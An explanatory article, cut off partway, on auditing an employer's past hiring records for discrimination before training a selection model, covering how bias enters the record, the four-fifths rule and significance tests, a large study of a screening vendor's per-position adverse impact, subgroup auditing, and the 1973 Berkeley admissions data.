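# Auditing past hiring data for discrimination before building a selection model

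## What a hiring record contains and how bias gets into it

An audit of past hiring data is a search through an employer's files for signs that the employer treated some groups of applicants unfairly. These files, called the hiring record, contain what the employer stored about past applicants, including their qualifications, their scores, the decisions it made and, for the people it hired, their later performance. Many employers, or the vendors they pay, now use such records to build a selection model, which is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants. Before the model is built, auditors look for harm to a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes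 cover age and disability.

The audit comes before the model because a model trained on past hiring decisions tends to make similar ones, and it does so for every later applicant.

### The stages and what they leave behind

Hiring usually runs through application, screening, interview and offer, followed by performance review for people who accept. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes the hiring record of a Fortune 500 company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The record covers 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. An online portal collected applicants' degrees, work history, internships and referrals, along with their self-reported race and gender. Recruiters screened applicants on that information alone, without meeting them, and rejected 95%. The rest had a first interview, often a business case, and the best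 of these went on to interviews with the people they might work for. The hiring team then graded each candidate on a rubric for technical skill, communication and cultural fit, and voted on whether to make an offer, with nine interviews in ten ending without a hire.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) reports a similar funnel at eight US technology companies. The data covered 799,000 applicants for 3,608 postings and came from applicant tracking systems, the software that logs applications and moves them from stage to stage. The average posting drew 233 applicants. About 36 passed screening, 7 got beyond the first interview and 2 received offers.

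Records made after the offer are usually kept in a different computer system. *Decision Traces* (2026) describes the work of linking these records at a Fortune 500 insurance carrier, for 10,765 agents who joined between 2022 and 2025. The tracking system recorded whom the company had hired, the personnel system recorded the agents' production milestones, and a third source held personality assessment scores. Only the linked data showed which early signals were associated with later output. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the firm's hires.

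So a hiring record is rarely one tidy table, and its columns are of different kinds:

| Kind of column | Examples | Who has an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | degree, years of experience, test result | nearly every applicant |
| Scores given by people | interview rating, rubric grade | applicants who reached that stage |
| Decisions | screened out, invited, offered | applicants who reached that stage |
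| Later performance | review rating, sales, time in the job | people the employer hired |

The kinds of information in a hiring record are easy to confuse. A rating of "strong" is one person's opinion on one day, but it can look like a fact about the candidate, such as a degree. Software also adds scores. In the pipeline that *Better Together* (2025) describes, recruiters see a score for how well the keywords in a résumé match the job, and an AI system also interviews some applicants before any recruiter looks at them.

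Decisions are not pure judgments of merit either. The recruiters in that pipeline had no fixed rule or scoring rubric, and the length of the shortlist depended on how many interview slots were free. "Not invited" may therefore mean that a candidate was unsuitable or that no slots were left. Hiring records often contain only the decision. Parasurama and Ipeirotis had only yes-or-no outcomes, so they trained models on résumés and job descriptions to reconstruct the scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their model of recruiters' screening decisions reached 0.83 and their model of hiring managers' decisions reached 0.68.

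### Where the bias comes in

Bias here means error or disadvantage that systematically works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it. It can enter through who applied, how people scored the applicants, and whom the employer chose, since it could later observe only those people.

Some people are filtered out before they apply for a job. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research across several disciplines, describes how this happens. Advertising platforms that optimize for clicks show job adverts to audiences that follow gender and race stereotypes, even when the employer sets neutral targets. Stereotypically male language in an advert makes the job less attractive to women. Unrealistic lists of requirements put off people who lack one or two items, and the effect can be stronger in vulnerable groups. People who never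 saw the advert or were put off by it have no row in the hiring record, so every rate an auditor computes from the record covers only those who applied.

Scoring is the most familiar source of bias. Li and colleagues cite an ethnography of elite professional services firms in which recruiters favored applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash, and a study of hiring for software jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. Reviews that quick leave plenty of room for stereotypes. Bias can also affect ratings after hiring. Fabris and colleagues report that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees, and that employees with few managers from their own group may be at a disadvantage where personal ties raise ratings.

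Even a simple number such as time in the job can mislead. Groups that face more harassment at work may leave sooner, and a model trained to predict long tenure will then score later applicants from those groups lower. This kind of error is called label bias when it is in the label, the column the model learns to predict, and disadvantages one group.

Data on later performance exist only for people who got the job. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses data from three firms on one AI hiring platform. The data include 90-day retention for 8,119 applications, all from workers the firms had hired, but not for another 172,242 applications that arrived after the firms adopted the platform's screening tools, so under 5% of the total have an outcome. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) that a developer who works from an employer's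 files has no way at the outset to learn how the people it turned down would have performed. Researchers call this gap selective labels.

These sources of bias also compound. Fabris and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which decisions at each stage produce data that shape the next round of hiring. For example, a dismissal shortens someone's recorded tenure, and because models are often trained to predict tenure, the dismissal slightly affects whom the software recommends the next year.

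### How a model learns to repeat the record

Employers would like to predict good work, but they mostly have records of past decisions. Parasurama and Ipeirotis note that developers typically train screening models on past human screening decisions because data on true job performance are scarce. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 19 vendors of algorithmic assessments, they found that eight built their products from data on the client's past and current employees, and that vendors generally left clients to choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales or retention. They do not treat this as simple negligence, because nobody can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one, and human hiring has many of the same faults.

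A model can repeat past bias because training adjusts the weight on each feature of an application until the predictions match the label as closely as possible. If interviewers gave women lower ratings than men of equal ability, any feature more common among women will tend to be associated with low ratings, and a negative weight on that feature will make the predictions match the ratings more closely. Training cannot distinguish a feature associated with poor work from one associated with a rater's low opinion. Deleting the column for sex does not fix this, because other columns can act as proxies, neutral-looking variables that carry information about a protected trait.

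Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the standard example. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models tracked about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed, but raised the scores of résumés with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". They lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

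By 2015 Amazon had realized that its tool's ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. It edited the programs to neutralize particular terms, but that did not rule out the models finding other ways to sort candidates unfairly. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The models also often recommended unqualified people.

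Dastin does not state which label the models predicted, so the report does not fully support the usual explanation that the models learned from prejudiced hiring decisions. If they scored résumés by likeness to those the company already had, a mostly male pool could have produced the penalty on "women's" even if recruiters had made no unfair decisions. If they predicted which applicants got the job, the penalty suggests that recruiters had passed over women, or at least women with such résumés, more often than men. The list of penalized words does not distinguish between these explanations, but an audit of the underlying record, including rejected applicants, might have.

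Li and colleagues trained a conventional model to predict which applicants a firm would hire if it interviewed them, then simulated the model's choices on the firm's own applicants. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applications and 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview, but 4.2% of those the model chose. The share of women rose, however, and by one estimate the model's picks were about three times as likely to be hired as the recruiters' (32% against 10%). A second model, which gave extra credit to candidates with the most uncertain estimates, raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3%. A model trained on a one-sided record therefore tends to repeat the record's pattern, but how strongly depends on the model's design as well as the data.

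### A procedure that starts with the record

*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) sets out a five-step procedure for employers who want to correct for bias without breaking the law. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores.

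1. Clean up and process data from earlier hiring rounds: résumé scores, job-related test scores, scores from video interviews, grades, experience, and the job performance of those who got in.
2. Quantify uncertainty and bias. Clustering, in which an algorithm groups records with similar features, can help to show whether evaluations unfairly favor one group. Breakdowns by race, gender or age can point to past discrimination, and social science can help to explain the gaps.
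3. Construct a partial order, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs of candidates unranked because the evidence cannot separate them.
4. Adapt the selection method to accept such a ranking, generally by taking the candidates whom nobody clearly beats and choosing at random where the order gives no answer.
5. Audit the whole process for compliance, with a documented reason for each choice.

They illustrate step 3 with three candidates who score 82, 68 and 67 on a test that is accurate only to within 3 points, when the employer has two interviews to offer. Picking by raw score would shut out the candidate with 67 every time, although that candidate may well be better than the one with 68. For the social science in step 2, they cite scores on the SAT, the US college admission test, which some employers use even for applicants with advanced degrees. The average reading score in 2015 was 433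 for students from families with incomes below $20,000 and 570 for those from families with incomes above $200,000. A cutoff on that score therefore sorts applicants by family income, even though it looks neutral.

The search for unfair evaluation thus comes before any selection rule exists, and the later steps depend on it. For instance, the width of the range drawn around a candidate's score depends on the errors and bias found in step 2. Yet step 2 is only a few sentences long. It recommends using both clustering and demographic breakdowns but gives no guidance for when they disagree. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about bias are hard to check because a candidate's true ability is never really known, least of all for people the employer did not hire. *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023), a later version by the same three, keeps the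 second step almost word for word and adds a sixth, which is to return to the first step at least once a year.

### Three hundred applicants

A small fictional record shows how much room that second step leaves for bias. An employer had 300 applicants, 200 men and 100 women. All took a test, and half of the men and half of the women scored in the high band. Interviewers then met everyone and rated some as strong. The employer invited half of the applicants rated strong in each row to the next round, and nobody else.

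| | Applicants | Rated strong | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high band | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Men, low band | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Women, high band | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Women, low band | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| All men | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| All women | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The test band is a qualification, the rating is a score that people gave, and the invitation is a decision. The record has no column for later performance.

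The employer invited 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Men were also invited more often than women in the same test band, by 45% to 30% in the high band and 15% to 10% in the low. Among people with the same interview rating, the gap disappears, with half of the strong-rated men and half of the strong-rated women invited. These percentages are all correct, but they support different conclusions. An auditor could also ignore sex and use a clustering algorithm to form the groups. The dispute is over which comparison counts as evidence of discrimination. Much of it concerns whether an interviewer's "strong" rating is a qualification that a fair comparison should hold equal or something that itself needs explaining.

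## The view that selection rates by group come first

Regulators and personnel psychologists, who design and check employment tests, usually start with the last two rows of that table, which show that the employer invited 30% of the men and 20% of the women. They think an auditor should establish this gap before asking whether the interviewers were right about who was strong.

The official US version of this view is in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, adopted the Guidelines with three other agencies. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court had ruled that a neutral hiring requirement can be unlawful because of its effects on a group. Each agency responded with its own standards, and enforcement was sporadic, according to *The Uniform Guidelines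 on Employment Selection Procedures*, a history from SIOP, the professional society of industrial psychologists. The Guidelines gave all four agencies the same calculation for comparing groups' selection rates. The EEOC has since moved to rescind them, the National Law Review reports, but vendors and auditors still use the calculation.

### The calculation

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a 1979 companion to the Guidelines, breaks the calculation into four steps:

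1. Divide the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied.
2. Find the group with the highest rate.
3. Divide each group's rate by that highest rate. The result is the group's impact ratio.
4. Check whether any impact ratio is below four-fifths, or 0.8.

The last step is to apply the four-fifths rule. The agencies illustrate it with an employer that hires 60% of white, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact against American Indians only. In the record of 300 applicants, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67, well below 0.8.

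A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look further, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. A ratio above 0.8 does not rule it out either, because the agencies may still find discrimination based on other evidence, whatever the size of the gap.

The count is also limited because it excludes applicants who withdraw voluntarily and because the Guidelines do not treat recruiting as a selection procedure.

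### Why begin with rates

Anyone with a spreadsheet can compute a selection rate, and two auditors with the same record will get the same answer. The calculation also requires no view about who deserved the job. According to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a main attraction of group statistics in general is that an auditor can check them without assumptions about the underlying population. Comparing "similar" candidates requires deciding what makes candidates similar, which reopens the dispute over the interview ratings.

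Merit still matters on this view, but it comes second, and the employer has to supply the evidence. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is expected to show that the procedure is valid, for example with data linking the scores to important elements of job performance. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not have to show this. An employer who answers "the men simply interviewed better" should therefore be able to support that claim. The fictional employer could not, because its record has no column for later performance.

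An auditor can also use selection rates to find where in the process a group drops out. The impact ratio for a whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage, as long as the same group is the reference throughout. In the record of 300, interviewers rated 60% of the men and 40% of the women as strong, a ratio of 0.67. The employer then invited half of the strong-rated men and half of the strong-rated women, a ratio of 1. The overall ratio is therefore 0.67, and the whole gap arises in the ratings. The auditor then knows which stage to investigate, but not whether the ratings were wrong.

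Under the Guidelines, the auditor first computes selection rates for the total selection process for each job, and examines the separate stages only if the total shows adverse impact. This "bottom line" approach saves employers a lot of work, but it can miss offsetting effects. For example, a résumé screen may remove too many women while later interviews favor the women who remain, so the total shows no adverse impact. Anyone who plans to train a model on the screening decisions should compute the rates for that stage anyway, because the model will learn from those decisions alone, without the interview results that offset them.

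### When the rule and the significance test disagree

Even a fair process will produce unequal rates some of the time. The usual check on whether chance could explain a gap is the two-sample z-test. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the selection rates of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants, and let $\hat{p}$ be the selection rate of both groups together. Then

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

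The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. Chance alone would then produce a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time, and auditors conventionally call such a gap statistically significant.

For the 300 applicants, $\hat{p}$ is 80/300, or 0.267. The denominator is 0.054, so the gap of 0.10 gives a z of about 1.85. The record fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is not statistically significant. The gap in interview ratings one stage earlier, 60% against 40%, is significant, with a z of about 3.3.

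If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.9, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But the difference has a z-score of about 7.1, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. Had the employer selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 500 more of them.

The ratio measures the size of a gap regardless of the number of applicants, while z grows with that number. A record of 600 applicants with the same rates of 30% and 20% would have a z of 2.6.

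The agencies deliberately chose the ratio as their main tool because, the EEOC argues, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference when an employer selects few people. When the numbers are large, the EEOC treats even a small gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Its example is a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record. In the illustrative figures, 90% of Hispanic applicants and 96% of non-Hispanic white applicants pass, a ratio of 0.94. But the rule disqualifies Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often (10% versus 4%). An auditor who computes only the ratio of selection rates will miss such gaps when nearly everyone passes.

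The z-test's approximation is unreliable when equal treatment would put fewer than about five people in any cell of the table, so statisticians then usually use Fisher's exact test. It holds the totals fixed and calculates how often a random allocation of the jobs would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. The agencies describe an employer that hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, the same as in the record of 300. But if the employer had drawn four names at random from the 30, it would have hired at most one woman 59% of the time, so an auditor can conclude almost nothing from these numbers.

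The agencies suggest a rougher check that needs no statistics: asking whether one different hire would reverse the result. It would in the case of the four hires, because hiring two women and two men would have made the women's selection rate higher than the men's. In the record of 300, the employer would have had to give seven of the men's invitations to women before the women's rate passed the men's.

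How an auditor should read the record of 300 therefore depends on how they combine the two tests. Under the agencies' approach, it would usually count as adverse impact, because the ratio is well below 0.8 and the numbers are not tiny. Many researchers require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z, so they would flag neither this record nor the one with 20,000 applicants.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance instead of whether it differs from zero. If the tolerance is the four-fifths line, women in the record of 300 would need a selection rate of 24%, but theirs is 20%. The shortfall of 4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so this test would not flag the record. The standard for flagging a record is demanding, and a small employer could almost never fail the test.

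Because each rule gives a different answer, it makes sense to choose the rule before looking at the data and to report the rates, the ratio, the test result and the counts.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of selection rates in algorithmic hiring, shows that which records are counted together can matter more than which test is used. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to compare the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The model scored each applicant and recommended those with a score of 0.5 or more.

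The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and nobody could have read them all.

The pooled rates look unremarkable. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic, 53.3% from Asian and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with a similar result.

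Bommasani and colleagues then computed the rates separately for each position, since adverse impact is assessed job by job under the Guidelines. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
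|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The researchers could test 772 of the 1,746 positions, and 82 of those 772 (10.62%) show adverse impact against Black applicants.

The correction in the last column accounts for the number of tests. When there is no real gap, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm about one time in twenty, so 772 tests of fair positions could be expected to produce nearly 39 significant results. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance if there is no real gap. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. The smallest must be at most 0.05 × 1/772, the second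 at most 0.05 × 2/772, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value in the ranking that meets its threshold, then flags that position and every position ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

The correction removes 54 flags for Black applicants and leaves 82, and it removes nearly all the flags for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose to investigate particular employers. An auditor of one job in one company runs only a few tests and may have little to correct, but one who tests every job, stage and group in a large employer's files has the same problem as the researchers.

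The flagged positions were popular. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions, 25.87% of all their applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Asian applicants sent 115,317, or 14.74% of their applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-recommended group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is the share of their applications.

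#### Why pooling misleads

The summary explains the result with an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each. The tool recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. Each group receives 110 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1 overall, but the ratio in finance is 0.5.

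Pooling can also create a gap that no job has. Suppose an employer takes half the applicants for one job and a tenth for another, with no difference between men and women in either. If 80 of 100 men apply for the first job and 80 of 100 women for the second, the employer will take 42% of the men and 18% of the women. An auditor who computes one rate for the whole company would report a ratio of 0.43, and a search for prejudiced recruiters would find none. (The difference in where people apply may be worth investigating, but it is a different problem.)

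Per-job rates are the better default for both reasons, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend them to regulators. They note that the worked example accompanying New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, appears to merge data across positions and even employers. Grouping jobs by occupation did not solve the problem in their data either. The average ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Bana told HR Dive that she had expected the vendor's algorithms to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit's finding at face value.

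#### The applicants with no recorded race

About 60% of applicants in the data have no race on file. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it, which would have introduced other errors. They expect their results to understate adverse impact. Some of the people with no recorded race must have applied to the flagged positions, so more Black and Asian applicants faced adverse impact than they counted. Some positions with too few disclosures to test probably have adverse impact as well.

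Both reasons hold for the number of people and positions affected, but they are weaker for the percentage. If people who decline to state their race fare differently from those who state it, the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.62%, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Any employer's records have this weakness if race is missing for about half the people in them.

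The study also has no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. Bommasani and colleagues say that this does not affect the finding of adverse impact, since under US law such a finding can be enough to begin an investigation. They do not claim that hiring for the positions broke the law. Bana advises employers to assess merit by occasionally letting a random subset of applicants through the first screen and seeing how they do.

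#### Rejection everywhere

Selection rates for one job don't show what happens to a person who applies to many. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. Both shares are higher than they would be if the decisions had been independent. By comparison, in an earlier experiment in which economists sent some 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was what independent decisions would produce.

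They also asked pymetrics to run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a realistic range of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This pattern doesn't appear in a single employer's hiring record, so only a vendor or a regulator with data from many employers could find it.

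### Black women at General Motors

Selection rates by race and by sex can both look fair while the employer shuts out a group defined by the two together. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system that they said discriminated against Black women. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, partly because the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a hypothetical employer that hires 50 Black men, 50 white women, no Black women and no white men. If equal numbers from all four groups had applied, men and women would have the same selection rate, as would Black and white applicants. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

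The agencies agreed with the court on the practical question. The EEOC tells employers that they need not compare subgroups such as Black women, because a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. It adds, however, that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. The EEOC may be right about the probability, since an employer that excluded a subgroup without showing a disparity by race or by sex would be unusual. But a selection model can combine features in ways that no recruiter would, and Kearns and colleagues found less extreme disparities of this kind when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

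In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black women in 8.48% of the positions tested and against Black men in 9.67%, both a little below the figure for Black applicants as a whole. They conclude that the disparities follow race regardless of sex. But 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.43% of Black men's to positions with adverse impact against Black men, compared with 25.87% in the analysis by race alone. Part of the increase may arise because the impact ratio compares each group with the one selected most often, and the highest of eight rates will tend to be higher than the highest of four. Even so, an audit by race alone would have missed many of these applications.

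### Searching every subgroup

The number of groups grows quickly as an auditor combines traits. Two sexes, the five racial and ethnic groups in the Guidelines, two age bands and disability status make 40 groups, and each further yes-or-no trait doubles the number. With 300 applicants, 40 groups would average between seven and eight people each.

Kearns and colleagues proposed searching all the groups that an auditor can define by simple rules over protected traits. For each group, the auditor multiplies the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, then looks for the largest product. The rules must be simple because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong, so an unrestricted search would always find something.

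They proved that this search is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning, finding a rule that predicts better than guessing when no rule fits perfectly. No efficient method can be expected to solve it in every case. They used linear regression to look for the worst-treated group, because ordinary learning algorithms often do well at such problems in practice. They tried the method on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes.

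Hsu and colleagues point out that a heuristic search that finds no mistreated group does not prove that none exists. Their own method comes with a guarantee, but only for groups of a particular shape in data that follow a bell curve, which columns for sex and race do not. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes subgroups as combinations of yes-or-no choices and uses a solver to look for the one with the greatest disparity. But Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from shortcuts and rounding, so a solver's failure to find a mistreated group is not quite proof that none exists.

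Computing is rarely a problem for most employers, since a laptop can check 40 groups, or 4,000, one at a time. The harder problem is having too few people in each group. Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of applicants, which hides small groups. Suppose 3 of the 300 applicants belong to some combined group and the employer invited none of them. Their rate is 27 percentage points below the overall rate, but they are only 1% of applicants, so their weighted gap is 0.0027. The weighted gap for women as a whole is 0.022, about eight times as large.

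*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) drops both the weighting and the fixed threshold. A fixed threshold would treat a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. The paper's procedure uses a version of the z-test when every cell of the table has at least 30 people. For smaller groups, it starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts, and reports a range of plausible gaps. It flags the group if that range excludes zero. The paper describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, but the rule limits their ratio, and the record of 300 has a difference of only 0.10.

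They also calculate how small a group can be and still yield a finding. If the employer rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections. If it rejects 90%, a group needs 35 members even if all of them are rejected. Recruiters at the firm that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% at the first screen, so by the same reasoning a group there would need about 70 members, all rejected. Many combined groups in an ordinary hiring record will never reach that size.

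*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared nine variants of a set of applications with the originals and checked how many candidates stayed in the top ten for five jobs. Impact ratios ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Three of the nine Fisher's exact tests were significant before the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, and none were significant after it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests language models acting as agents, found one impact ratio below 0.8 in 34 comparisons, and that result remained significant after correction. In that comparison, a model selected 50.0% of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of the same profiles with names typical of Black women. But the set had only 24 invented profiles, and the four-fifths rule is easily broken with so few.

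Correction also makes disparities harder to detect for every group, especially small ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a disparity that is larger than chance could explain. It states that a result of zero means nobody could certify a disparity from that sample, and a real one may remain. An audit that finds no disparity against Black women over 50 should therefore state how many applied and how large a gap the test could have detected.

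Under the Guidelines, the remedy for small numbers is to gather more data, either from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. An employer with one hiring record would combine several years of applications for the same job, provided its selection method did not change during that time.

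## The view that only similar candidates should be compared

Economists and statisticians often object that the bottom rows of the table of 300 applicants combine people who should not be compared with each other. The men and women who apply for a job may differ in the skills it requires, so a raw gap in selection rates does not by itself show unequal treatment. On this view, the auditor should make a conditional comparison, which compares groups only among candidates with the same stated qualifications.

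Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for an accounting job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold the required certificate. The employer interviews half of the certified applicants of each sex and nobody else. It therefore interviews 30% of the men and 20% of the women, the same rates as in the record of 300, but certified men and women have the same chance of an interview. A second employer also has 100 applicants of each sex, but 40 of the men and 60 of the women hold the certificate, and it interviews 30 certified applicants of each sex and nobody else. Its impact ratio is 1, yet certified men have a 75% chance of an interview and certified women 50%. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would investigate the first employer and clear the second.

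US courts have described discrimination in similar terms. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, quote a 1996 federal appeals ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way toward someone of another race, age or sex if "everything else had been the same". Statistically, this means that once an auditor knows the relevant qualifications, knowing the person's group should not help predict the decision. Zhang, Ying and Miao add that this is a minimum requirement, because an employer who decided by tossing a coin would also meet it.

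### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known example comes from university admissions. In the fall of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The impact ratio is just under 0.8, and with so many applicants chance could not plausibly explain the gap. *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a set of course notes based on a statistics textbook, breaks the figures down for six majors. (The notes print 835 men for major A, a slip for 825.)

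| Major | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Across these six majors, Berkeley admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and were only 3 or 4 points behind in the other two. Half of the men had applied to majors A and B, which were easy to get into, and only 7% of the women had. Weighting each major's rates by its total number of applicants gives an overall admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women.

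Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell published the original analysis in *Science* in 1975. They found a statistically significant gap in few departments, and about as many of those seemed to favor women as men. When they pooled the data, accounting for each department making its own decisions, they found a small but significant bias in favor of women.

They attributed the overall gap between men and women in graduate admissions to earlier schooling and socialization, which had steered women away from departments that required more mathematics and toward more crowded ones. They assumed that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally well qualified, and did not compare individual applicants' grades or test scores. The study is therefore strong evidence for comparing applicants to the same department, but much weaker evidence that admissions committees treated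 equally qualified people equally. Many retellings add that someone sued the university over the figures, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found that the lawsuit never existed.

Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, noticed in another set of admissions data that wherever one sex had an advantage, it was the sex with fewer applicants to the program. An auditor might also look for this pattern. All six Berkeley majors fit it, although most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

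Jobs are an employer's equivalent of departments. But applicants to Berkeley chose their departments, while some employers decide which job to consider a person for. If recruiters move women who apply for sales jobs into administrative ones, an auditor who compares only candidates considered for the same job will miss that move.

### A regression with a group term

An auditor can compare similar candidates by reading the rows of a table if there are only one or two qualifications. With ten, hardly any two candidates match on all of them, so auditors usually use regression, which estimates how the outcome changes with each variable while the others stay fixed.

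1. Give each applicant an outcome of 1 if the employer invited them and 0 if it did not.
2. Code sex and test band the same way, with 1 for a woman and 1 for the high band.
3. Write the outcome as a sum of these columns and an error:

$$\text{invited} = a + b \cdot \text{woman} + c \cdot \text{high band} + \text{error}$$

4. Have a computer find the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the squared errors as small as possible in total.
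5. Read off $b$, which is the average difference between women and men in the same band, and divide it by its standard error to see whether chance could explain it.

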